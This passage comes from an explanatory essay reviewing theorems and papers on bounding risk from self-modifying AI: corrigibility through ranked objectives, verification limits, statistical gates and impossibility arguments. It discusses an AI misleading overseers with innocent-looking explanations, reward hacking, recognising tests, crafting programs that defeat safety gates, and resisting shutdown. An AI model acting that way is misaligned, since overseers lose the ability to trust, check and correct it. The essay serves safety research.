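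One of Brcic and Yampolskiy's new results is relevant to monitoring a model's reasoning. Suppose an AI has to explain each decision to a person who can veto it. Any explanation shorter than a complete record of the calculation leaves something out, so several explanations can fit the same decision. An AI that understands the person well could choose harmful decisions that also have an innocent explanation. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch the proof, and their argument assumes that the AI wants to deceive the person.

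They conclude that a 100 percent guarantee of safety is impossible but that probabilistic guarantees are possible. They base the first claim on the limits of deduction and on the fact that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The first reason is weak because people can prove things about particular programs. The second is stronger, as the assumptions behind the seL4 proof show. Whether a probabilistic guarantee is good enough depends partly on how risk accumulates over the agent's lifetime.

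### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to show why full alignment is difficult and what people might achieve instead. AAAI, a leading AI conference, accepted his two papers on the subject for its January 2026 meeting.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as communication among N agents, including people and AIs, about M objectives, such as honesty and harmlessness. Each objective depends on which of D possible states the task is in. The agents may start with different beliefs, and they exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expectations about every objective differ by at most ε.

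Nayebi summarizes both papers in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. For a fixed ε, the number of bits that N agents with M objectives must exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to MN². Going from five objectives to 500 multiplies this minimum by 100, and doubling the number of agents multiplies it by four. This quadratic growth matters less if the AIs have to agree only with people, not with one another. The bound holds for any method of communication, even between perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

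The number of states, D, can add much more to the effort of reaching agreement. Under assumptions about communication that Nayebi considers natural, the effort for these ideal agents also grows in proportion to D. A task with 100 independent yes-or-no features has more than 10^30 states. For agents with limited computing power that learn about the task by sampling, the effort can grow exponentially with D if they have to agree about rare events. An event with a probability of one in a million has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. Nayebi concludes that some reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces because nobody can cover every rare case.

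These bounds describe the worst case, and the first bound alone doesn't establish Nayebi's claim that aligning an AI with "all human values" is intractable. Work that grows in proportion to M is usually manageable, but it becomes unmanageable if M is enormous, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of the world. Human values overlap, though, and people may be able to describe many of them with a few principles. Agreement also doesn't make an objective right, since people and AIs could both overlook a danger.

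### Ranking five objectives

If the work required grows with the number of objectives, one response is to choose a target that needs only a few. Nayebi chooses corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction. A corrigible agent doesn't resist shutdown or modification, doesn't manipulate people's use of the off switch, and creates only corrigible successors.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies an "off-switch game" between a person and an agent that may each know things the other doesn't. The agent can wait for the person's approval before acting, and the person can switch it off. Nayebi proves that no single unrestricted reward can guarantee corrigibility in general. If the reward for a task can grow without limit, it can outweigh any fixed penalty for disabling the switch.

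He therefore gives the agent five separate objectives, in this order of priority:

1. Defer to the person by waiting for approval.
2. Preserve the person's access to the off switch.
3. Tell the truth, in a sense the game defines formally.
4. Have little impact on what could be achieved later, judged by the agent's beliefs about the situation.
5. Do the assigned task, for a reward with a fixed maximum.

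The agent adds up its weighted scores, but the weights differ so much that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a breach of a higher one. Suppose each objective scores between 0 and 1, and any breach of a safety objective lowers its score by at least 0.1. If the task has a weight of 1 and low impact has a weight of 11, a low-impact breach lowers the total by at least 1.1, which is more than the task can add. Truthfulness then needs a weight above 120, because the two objectives below it can together add 12 points. Weights of 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1, from the top of the list to the bottom, are sufficient. This works only because the task reward has a maximum and a breach can't be arbitrarily small.

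Nayebi proves that the best strategy under such a ranking is exactly corrigible in a single round of the game. He extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. He also bounds the probability that the agent violates a safety property if it learns each objective with a mean-squared error of ε and its plans fall short of the best possible by at most ε. The failure probability grows linearly with these errors instead of exponentially. Nayebi also proves that the probability of losing control stays below 1 by some margin, though this guarantee would be weak if the margin were small.

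The theorems describe an agent that actually pursues these five objectives, so developers would still have to produce such an agent, which requires solving inner alignment. The errors also have to stay small after any distribution shift.

A reader of Nayebi's summary worried that a strict ranking of objectives could paralyse an agent. If the agent is never fully certain that it has satisfied its first objective, it might spend all its effort on tiny improvements to that objective and never reach the task. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives test the agent's next step and don't depend on long-term predictions. The agent satisfies the first by waiting for approval, and can act once the person approves. The reader accepted that the mathematics works, but thought it would be hard to build an AI that was suitably short-sighted about safety.

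Nayebi presents this as the first general guarantee of corrigibility over many steps, but Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already designed a safety layer for highly capable agents and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Nayebi's distinctive contributions include covering agents that can't observe everything and giving bounds for errors in learning and planning.

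Together, Nayebi's papers give a reason to expect that narrow targets may be tractable even if full alignment is not. Corrigibility needs five objectives however many values people hold, and people who disagree about ethics may still agree on keeping an off switch. This avoids the difficulty of handling many objectives, but the number of possible states remains a problem because truthfulness and low impact may depend on almost anything in the world. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations most important for safety, which requires identifying them first.

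The five objectives also break the control problem into parts, with a proof about how the parts combine. People can define each objective separately, and the gaps between the weights keep the agent from trading safety for success at its task. The proof does not cover agents that an attacker has changed. Nayebi shows, by reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility.

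A randomized algorithm can, however, certify safety over a fixed number of steps in polynomial time. The owner can prove the result to an inspector without revealing private details of the agent. Nayebi suggests repeating such checks regularly, but an agent could still pass each one while preparing to cause harm after the last step that check covers.

### Checking a system that rewrites itself

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, creates a difficulty for an AI that designs its own successors. Suppose the AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe, and the successor will take only actions that it can prove safe. The AI could try to argue that the successor is safe because whatever the successor proves must be true. But if both use the same proof system, the AI can't establish that premise in general, because a consistent system powerful enough for such reasoning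 can't prove its own soundness.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses Löb's theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of self-improving AI, and so recommends managing the risk and accepting a small error rate. The theorem does not stop an AI from proving that a particular successor is safe by analysing how that successor works, though this may be very difficult if the successor is much more capable than the AI.

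Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a broader claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a June 2026 preprint that names no journal or conference as having reviewed it. The paper begins with a trilemma, according to which no checker for general AI can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time.

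Within one finite environment, the hardest safety questions are at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so a polynomial-time checker can't answer them all unless P equals PSPACE. Across all finite environments, the problem is undecidable, which follows from a 1950 theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot. Both results concern worst cases. A checker can still be sound and fast if it sometimes rejects safe systems, so the trilemma doesn't rule out choosing to build systems that are easy to check.

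Gumbau Mezquita then considers a fixed, computable rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether this change leaves its safety status the same. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, and relies on two strong assumptions about the rule:

- It must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and leave a program that never answers unsafe. The paper concedes that a builder may be able to avoid the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, at some cost to self-improvement.
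- If two programs behave identically, their successors must behave identically too. Real training need not meet this condition, because two networks can give the same answers with different internal numbers and then diverge as training continues.

The paper concludes from this theorem that even when people know the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, as one of the paper's own examples shows. There, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule for producing the next version turns each program into one that can answer only when the input is zero. The next version is therefore never safe, and a checker that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present version is safe, which the conclusion takes as known. For some other rules, though, no algorithm can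 decide whether the next version is safe even when the present one is.

The paper also concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. The hospital pump is a counterexample. Its program could learn a better dosing schedule every night, and the proof of its dose limit would remain valid because the code that enforces the limit stays the same.

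Another theorem in the paper shows that if a tester examines a finite set of a system's responses, someone can construct a system that responds correctly to those tests and wrongly to everything else. The theorem does not cover a checker that reads the code. A system is also unlikely to end up built around the tests by accident, but such a system is a reasonable model of an agent that recognizes when people are testing it.

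Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI can't solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of understanding the first would need a supervisor of its own. This assumes that the supervisor, like the first AI, keeps rewriting itself. People could use a fixed supervisor instead, and a simple proof checker can verify proofs from a far more capable system. The paper's point about timing is more useful. If a new version starts work before its check is complete, it acts without approval in the meantime, which developers can prevent by making it wait.

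None of these theorems shows that a particular agent is unsafe or that nobody could prove it safe.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | Deciding for every program and input whether the program halts | Deciding this for particular programs |
| Rice's theorem | Deciding for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour | Checking features of the text that guarantee the behaviour |
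| Containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues | A strategy that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one | Strategies that also stop some harmless programs, and designs that people can prove harmless |
| No free lunch theorems | A learning method that is better than others on average over all possible problems | Methods that exploit the structure of real problems |
| Löb's theorem | A general proof, within a consistent system, that the system is sound | Proofs about particular successors |
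| Nayebi's lower bounds | Cheap agreement in the worst case when there are many objectives, agents or states | Agreement on a few objectives in the situations that matter most |
| Nayebi's results on corrigibility | A guarantee from a single unrestricted reward, and a decision about every hacked agent | Ranked objectives, and checks over a fixed number of steps |
| Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma | A checker that is sound, complete and tractable in the worst case | Sound, fast checkers that reject some safe systems |
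| Gumbau Mezquita's persistence theorem | Deciding for every program whether a rule of the stated kind preserves its safety status | Restricted changes, and proofs about a particular system |

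## Which catastrophic errors can be modelled and bounded

Whether people can bound the risk from an agent depends on what could make it fail. Suppose an AI agent operates a large dam. It forecasts rain, decides when to open the gates, and regularly rewrites parts of its own software. Five classes of error could lead it to flood the valley below, and people would need different evidence about each.

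### Five classes of error

Some errors are random faults with known rates. A cosmic ray can change a value in the computer's memory, or a gate motor can burn out. Engineers measure how often these faults happen, add spare parts, and calculate the chance that a part and all its spares fail together. Johnson and Butler of NASA point out in *Design for Validation* that this calculation is manageable only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. The calculated bound no longer holds if the parts wear out faster than expected or one cause disables several spares at once.

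Engineers can rule out other errors by proof. They might prove that the gate controller never releases more than 2,000 cubic metres of water a second, whatever command it receives. This limit is guaranteed only if the proof's stated assumptions are true, for example that the position sensors work and that the agent can't reprogram the controller.

People know about some errors only through testing. Nobody can prove that the agent's rain forecasts are good, but the operators can compare thousands of them with the rain that fell. This gives them a bound on the forecast error in similar weather. They can no longer rely on this bound if the climate changes or the agent rewrites its forecasting program.

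Errors the agent chooses have no fixed rate. If flooding the valley would help the agent achieve a goal, the chance of a flood depends on whether it can find a way to cause one. People can bound such errors by making the harmful action impossible, or by proving a limit that holds for every strategy the agent could use. A low failure rate from a period when the agent had nothing to gain from a flood is poor evidence of how it will behave when it does.

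Unmodelled errors are missing from the list of errors that the safety argument relies on. For example, the released water might stir up poisonous sediment that nobody knew about. People can't calculate the rate of an error they haven't thought of, but they can limit the damage, such as by keeping houses off the floodplain. They can also check how often similar lists turned out to be incomplete, though that record is of little use for a new kind of agent.

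If engineers bound the first four classes at one in a billion but there is a one in a thousand chance of a fatal omission, the total risk is about one in a thousand. Engineers make progress partly by moving errors from one class to another. For example, once they discover the sediment, they can test for it or build a barrier. A more capable agent can move errors in the other direction, such as by learning to reprogram the gate controller.

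### How risk accumulates

Even a small risk becomes large if people take it often enough. Suppose round n ends in catastrophe with probability pₙ, given that no earlier round did. A round could be a day of operation or one change to the agent's code. The chance of surviving N rounds is the product of the chances of surviving each, so the cumulative failure probability is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

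If every round has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving a million rounds is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. After ten million rounds, that chance is more than 99.99 percent.

Suppose the risk in round n is one in a million divided by n². It falls from one in a million in the first round to one in a hundred million in the tenth and one in a trillion in the thousandth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the total risk stays below about 1.65 in a million however many rounds there are. The risk in each round therefore has to shrink fast enough to keep the total small, but it never has to reach zero.

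If the risk in round n shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/n², a catastrophe is eventually certain, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. But the sum grows so slowly that, if the first round's risk is one in a million, the total risk after a billion rounds is only about 21 in a million. For a system with a limited life, the total risk over that life matters more than the risk over infinitely many rounds.

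The risk may also grow with each new version of an agent. If the first version had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and that chance doubled with each new version, the twentieth version alone would have a 52 percent chance of causing one.

Each pₙ is conditional on surviving the earlier rounds, so the total risk stays low if it all comes from one shared cause. Suppose a design has a one in a million chance of containing a flaw that causes a catastrophe in the first round, and otherwise never fails. The cumulative risk then stays at one in a million, however many rounds follow. A shared cause of failure is dangerous among safeguards that should back one another up, but over many rounds it is much safer than a new, independent risk each time.

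### What testing can establish

Testing can bound a failure rate if the tests are independent and match real use. If a system fails each test with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent, or about 3/n. So 3,000 consecutive passes justify a bound of one in a thousand.

To show by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of such software. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling number of failures as programmers fix faults,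 need too much testing as well.

A system may be that reliable even though nobody can show it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that a requirement for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour prompted their earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued there that the strictest requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the difficulty is more often in demonstrating reliability than in achieving it.

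If people initially consider every failure probability equally likely, then after n tests pass they should see about a 50 percent chance that the next n tests will all pass. So a year without a catastrophe is, by itself, a weak reason to expect none in the next century.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can test many copies of a model at once. A million copies could complete three billion hours of tests in about four months. But the tests have to resemble real use, which is difficult if the agent can recognize a test or if a realistic test could itself cause the catastrophe. Developers also have to restart the count of test hours after each change, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect safety. If an agent changed itself once a day, they would need 125 million copies running around the clock to finish the tests between changes.

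### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* considered agents that change themselves far more often than people could test them, and introduced a draft paper based on research with Marcello Herreshoff. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent "tiling" if it approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

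Yudkowsky wanted an agent to be able to change itself a billion times in succession without each change adding an independent chance of catastrophe. In mathematics, if the axioms are true and every proof is valid, the billionth theorem is as certain as the first, so nearly all the risk lies in the axioms. He thought proofs were plausible here because an agent would at first change itself inside a computer chip, which behaves almost deterministically. He considered statistical testing unsuitable for changes that might cause a catastrophe, such as those to the code that represents the agent's goals.

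The difficulty arises from Löb's theorem when an AI and its successor share a proof system. Let T be a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. By the theorem, if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can prove φ. If T could prove this statement for every φ, including the false claim that 0 = 1, it would prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So T cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

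In the simplest version of the problem, an agent using T therefore can't justify trusting everything that its successor proves with T. It could give the successor a weaker proof system and use its own to prove that the weaker one is sound. But each successor would have to give an even weaker system to the agent it builds, so a line of agents that started with 100 levels would run out after 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in simple settings, but they did not find a decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities, as any agent in the real world would have to.

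One commenter on the post objected that statistical methods can also give guarantees as strong as a failure probability below 10^−100. Yudkowsky answered that, for a typical optimization problem, this would take about 10^100 tests. He said he would accept a statistical technique if its assumptions were true, but he expected the assumptions to be the problem.

The disagreement is partly about what the tests measure, because people can be almost certain about an average and still know very little about a rare catastrophe. For a score between 0 and 1, about 1.2 million independent tests are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01, with less than a 10^−100 chance of missing that margin. But those tests would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in a billion runs.

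### Bounding risk without proofs

The commenter also proposed using a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. An example is the money of a gambler who can't borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the gambler plays. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $1,000 would have more than $1 on average.

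The money can be replaced with a risk score that reaches 1 exactly when a catastrophe happens. If the score starts at one in a thousand and no action raises its expected value, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is at most one in a thousand. The agent can still take risks, provided it expects to learn something that makes its later actions correspondingly safer.

Another participant objected that this mostly restates the goal without explaining how to achieve it. The commenter replied that restating it was useful because it suggests how an agent could weigh risk against information. Yudkowsky asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, since test results from one context may not hold in another. The commenter was right that proofs aren't the only way to bound risk over a long period, but somebody still has to calculate a risk score that is accurate even for catastrophes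 that have never happened.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use similar mathematics for a more modest purpose. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues require statistical evidence instead of a proof:

1. The developers choose a total error budget, such as 5 percent, and give the kth proposed change a share of 5 percent divided by k(k + 1). The first change gets 2.5 percent and the hundredth about 0.0005 percent. The shares never add up to more than 5 percent.
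2. They compare the new version with the current one on fresh tasks and keep a running total that starts at 1. For example, the total might grow by 10 percent when only the new version solves a task and shrink by 10 percent when only the current one does.
3. They adopt the change only if the total reaches 1 divided by its share of the budget. That is 40 for the first change and about 200,000 for the hundredth.

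If the new version is no better, the total is a supermartingale, so the chance that it ever reaches the threshold is at most that change's share of the 5 percent limit. The chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't improve the average score is therefore at most 5 percent, however many changes the agent proposes.

Shrinking the risk in this way requires surprisingly few extra tests. Suppose a change raises the average score by one percentage point and developers want a 90 percent chance of detecting the increase. A formula from Wu and colleagues for a simpler, fixed-size test gives about 240,000 tests for the first change and about a million for the millionth.

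*PACE* (2026), by Wu and colleagues, proposes a similar method and notes that developers of self-modifying agents usually adopt changes based on estimated improvements, without guarding against errors in those estimates. Wu and colleagues simulated this practice by adopting any change that looked better in eight quick comparisons. Under the looser of two accuracy requirements, 76.5 percent of the simulated runs included at least one adopted change that was not an improvement.

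The guarantee covers the average score, not the worst case, so a change that raises the average by one percentage point and adds a one in a billion chance of catastrophe would count as an improvement. The guarantee also requires that the agent can't alter the evaluation or the record of the error budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) points out that self-modifying agents break the usual assumptions because they produce their own data and evaluators. Sengupta's system freezes the main model and allows changes only to a small add-on and the surrounding software. The gate that accepts or rejects changes can then select only from what the frozen model could already do.

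The tasks may change too. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) assumes that users' tasks have the same distribution whichever version of the agent they are using. The assumption is reasonable for a coding assistant but not for an agent that transforms the economy, because its actions would change what people ask of it.

A change can also improve a test score while making the agent worse. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of changes that each raise the score on a limited test and lower the true score. For instance, an agent judged on its first hour of work could keep getting faster in that hour by leaving more problems for later.

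### Errors that depend on the gate

Besides exploiting a poor measure, an agent that knows how a gate works can write a program designed to make the gate wrong. Moser and colleagues construct such a program using the method that proves the halting problem undecidable. The program runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always returns a verdict is therefore wrong about this program, even if it is right about nearly all others.

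The gate's average error rate therefore doesn't bound the errors that an agent chooses. Using a random gate doesn't solve the problem. If a random gate always finished and erred on each program with a probability of at most one in three, someone could work through all its possible coin tosses and take the more likely verdict. The resulting gate would never be wrong, which the first result rules out.

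Developers can avoid this trap by limiting which programs they allow. If every program has to finish within a fixed time, the gate can take longer than that to check what each one does. The gate can also reject any program it can't assess, though this means losing some improvements. Hiding the gate may prevent an agent from finding the troublesome program, but that program still exists, whether or not anyone can write it.

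### Scrivens's theorem

Arsenios Scrivens argues that many gates fail even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers an agent that proposes an endless series of changes and a classifier that uses each change's features to judge whether it is safe. Let δₙ be the chance that the classifier accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk stays bounded, and the sum of the tₙ to be infinite, so that the agent never runs out of useful changes.

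The theorem shows that no classifier can achieve both under three assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe changes overlap. Whatever features a safe change has, an unsafe one could have them too, and the two kinds must not differ too sharply in how often those features occur.
- The mix of changes stays the same over time. An extension allows it to vary within limits.
- The permitted risk shrinks at least as fast as c/n^p, where c is a constant and p is greater than 1.

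The proof shows that tₙ is at most C × δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If β is 2/3 and δₙ is 1/n², then tₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and those values have a finite sum. The classifier would have to become so strict that it would accept only a limited number of useful changes, even if the agent kept proposing them forever.

Scrivens also calculates what happens over a finite period. Suppose the classifier gives each change a danger score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If its chance of accepting each unsafe change must be no more than one in a million, it will accept about 87 of every million safe ones. At one in a billion, which is more suitable for catastrophes, it will accept fewer than one in a million. But with centres six standard deviations apart, it can accept about half of the safe changes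 even at one in a billion. So a good enough classifier could still be useful for a very long time.

Scrivens proposes verifying changes instead of classifying them. Suppose a robot's controller always keeps the robot at least a distance m from any obstacle, and a change of size s to the controller's parameters moves the robot's path by at most L × s. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe, and the gate only has to measure its size.

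*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested classifiers and the size check on a simulated robot whose controller had 240 parameters. None of the 18 classifiers met both requirements. One accepted 37 percent of unsafe changes and only 42 percent of safe ones. Another, which Scrivens kept retraining, rejected every change after step 42. The size check accepted all 500 changes it was given, and all of them were safe.

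The comparison was uneven because the changes given to the size check were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. With 240 parameters, a typical change of the size given to the classifiers would have been about 20 times too large to pass the size check, which would have rejected nearly all such changes.

The theorem and the proposed solution are also less compatible than Scrivens suggests. The size check accepts some changes and rejects others, so the theorem would apply to it if the assumptions held. They don't, because every change below the limit is safe, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there. Both results can be true only if the classifier has less information about each change than the size check has. A gate, whether it is called a classifier or a verifier, needs information that shows some changes are certainly safe.

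To go beyond the first limit, developers have to run the full safety test on a new version and measure the margin again, so the total risk depends on that test. Scrivens repeated the process while training a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and detected no violations, but estimated L instead of proving it. Scrivens says the experiment tests the mechanism, not whether the safety test is adequate. In an earlier experiment with the small language model GPT-2, "safe" meant only that the model hadn't become much worse at predicting text. Scrivens is the sole author of both papers, and the one that proves the theorem is labelled a preprint, with no journal or conference listed.

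### Unpredictable details and predictable totals

Some people doubt that anyone could bound the risk from a complex agent, because nobody can predict what it will do. They may cite chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. They may also cite computational irreducibility, which means that there is no quicker way to find out what a system will do than to follow every step. An agent acting in a changing world could be unpredictable for both reasons.

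But people can sometimes bound a total without predicting the details. Nobody can follow every molecule in a litre of air, but the pressure they together exert on the container is very steady. The litre holds about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and random variations in such a total are typically around one part in the square root of that number, or less than one part in a hundred billion. The variations cancel out because each molecule contributes very little and moves almost independently of the others.

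The same can be true of an agent that does many small, separate tasks. Suppose it handles a million refund requests of $100 each and wrongly approves 1 percent of them. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about 10,000, give or take a few hundred, and the company can plan for a loss of about $1 million. The company can't plan this way if a single decision could bankrupt it, or if the agent misunderstands the refund policy and so could make the same mistake a million times.

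A fixed limit can bound a system's behavior even when errors don't average out. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, moves chaotically but can't swing farther than its rods reach. Similarly, an agent can't give away more than $1 million if that is all the money it can obtain. This holds whatever the agent wants, as long as it can't get around the limit.

The comparison with a gas also assumes that nobody is trying to cause the unlikely event, and an agent might be. The chance that all the air in a room will collect in one half by random motion is small enough to ignore, but a person with an airtight partition and a pump could move it there deliberately.

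An outcome can also be more predictable when an agent is trying to achieve it. A beginner who plays chess against a strong computer can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing. People might likewise be able to predict the overall effect of a superintelligent agent without predicting its actions, but they would have to know what it was trying to achieve.

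## What an impossibility argument would have to establish

Some people compare the search for a way to control a superintelligent agent to the search for perpetual motion. Inventors worked on perpetual motion for centuries, and physicists can now explain why none of them could have succeeded. If control is impossible in the same way, someone should be able to give an argument of similar strength.

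### Impossibility results that settled a question

A perpetual motion machine, in the simplest sense, keeps doing work, such as lifting water, with no energy going in. Suppose the machine runs in a cycle, so that every part is back where it started after each turn. By the law of conservation of energy, the work done in one turn equals the energy that went in minus any increase in the energy stored in the machine. No energy went in and the stored energy hasn't changed, so the machine does no work. The argument doesn't depend on how the machine is built, so it applies to every design, including those nobody has thought of.

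The mathematician David Hilbert wanted a fixed set of axioms that would settle every mathematical statement. He also wanted a proof, by methods nobody doubts, that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no system could do this. For any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic and has proofs a machine could check, he constructed a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means that G is true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't help, because the larger system has its own true statement that it can't prove. Gödel also showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

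A more recent example is the CAP theorem, which concerns data stored on several computers. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. Suppose a bank keeps an account balance on two servers, and a broken cable stops them from communicating. A customer withdraws $100 through one server and then requests the balance from the other. The second server has received no message from the first, so it can't determine whether the withdrawal happened. It must either risk giving the wrong balance or refuse to answer, so no program can guarantee that it will always give a correct answer.

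All three results start from fixed definitions and premises that are true of every candidate. They then show that any candidate meeting the requirement would lead to a contradiction, so nobody has to examine designs one at a time.

These results also show which requirement people could relax. In the 1760s James Cox and John Joseph Merlin built a clock that was wound by changes in air pressure. It took energy from its surroundings, so it wasn't a perpetual motion machine, but its owner didn't have to wind it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent by using a principle from outside it. A bank can let a disconnected cash machine pay out up to $50 per customer, which keeps the machine useful and limits the bank's losses. An impossibility argument about control matters in practice only if no compromise of this kind would be good enough.

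### Yudkowsky's standard from 2006

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a standard that Yudkowsky set in 2006 for proving that nobody can build an AI with stable goals. The proof would have to establish at least one of two things:

- The AI can't modify itself, or copy itself to new hardware, in a way that lets people know its aims will stay stable.
- People can't reliably tie the AI's decisions to the consequences its programmers intended, as the AI represents them in its changing model of the world.

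In both cases, what the proof has to rule out is a "bounded low cumulative failure probability".

In the earlier example, an AI agent operates a dam, rewrites its own software, and has the goal of preventing floods in the valley. A proof of the first kind would show that nobody can be confident that this goal will survive thousands of rewrites. A proof of the second kind could succeed even if the goal survived. The agent may have learned to recognize floods from river gauge readings, and the proof would show that people can't ensure it will keep caring about the water, and not just the gauges, as its understanding improves.

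Under Yudkowsky's wording, an impossibility proof has to do more than show that the risk is above zero, because a very small total risk would still count as success. But the proof could work even if a stable AI is possible, provided that nobody could ever know that a particular AI was stable.

The standard covers only an agent's goals, though. Even if people couldn't keep its goals stable, they might limit what the agent can reach, oversee its work, or forbid it to modify itself. The standard also doesn't require the failure to be catastrophic. The dam agent's goals, for example, might change in some harmless way.

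### A fuller test

An argument that nobody can control a superintelligent agent should therefore meet five conditions:

1. It covers every design people could choose, including designs they choose because they are easy to check.
2. It shows either that failure is certain or that nobody can justify a bound on its probability, and it says which.
3. It shows that the errors it leaves unbounded include catastrophic ones.
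4. It states a time horizon, meaning the period over which the conclusion holds.
5. It still works if people settle for a narrower safety target.

An argument about unavoidable risk has to establish a level of risk that no design can go below, and show that this level is too large to accept. If P(d) is the probability that design d leads to catastrophe, there must be some number ε > 0 such that P(d) ≥ ε for every d. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that no design is perfectly safe, which means only that P(d) > 0 for every d. The weaker claim could be true even if engineers could make the risk as small as they liked, by building designs with risks of one in a thousand, one in a million, one in a billion and so on.

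It also matters whether an impossibility argument shows that failure is certain or only that nobody can bound its probability. If engineers have no drawings of an old bridge and can't inspect its interior, they can't justify a bound on the chance that it will collapse. It might stand for another century, but they should still keep heavy lorries off it. Similarly, an argument that nobody can bound the risk from an agent could be a good reason not to build it, but it wouldn't show that the agent would cause a catastrophe.

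The time horizon matters because small risks accumulate, so a catastrophe can be certain over infinite time but very unlikely over 500 years. An argument that covers infinite time may also prove too much, since people can't live on Earth forever even without AI.

A narrower target could make an agent easier to control, much as the $50 limit simplifies the bank's problem. Perhaps nobody can build an agent that satisfies everyone's values, but people might accept one that leaves them alive and lets them switch it off. They might also accept an agent that does only mathematics, or one that runs for only a year.

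An argument that the control problem can't be broken into parts must also show that no division produces parts whose guarantees people can establish separately and then combine. Showing that one division fails, such as the one between outer and inner alignment, isn't enough. Neither is finding parts that meet their specifications but form an unsafe whole, because people could write stricter specifications.

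Even a proof that covered every division would have to account for effort, because engineers can always divide an assume-guarantee proof in a way that saves no work. For systems that allow assume-guarantee proofs, "indivisible" can therefore only mean that no division makes the problem tractable. Li and colleagues' lower bound on the number of human judgements in a debate is a small example of a proof that accounts for effort. It limits how much any protocol can save under stated assumptions. Nobody has proved anything similar for the control problem as a whole.

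### Landry's argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that people can't keep artificial general intelligence safe in the long term. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentored, explained the argument to other AI safety researchers in 2023. Ellen wants the argument to follow the pattern of the historical proofs. It would define "control", "AGI" and "stay safe", state the rules that any such physical system must obey, and derive a contradiction. His explanation gives the definitions and outlines the reasoning but doesn't include the formal derivation.

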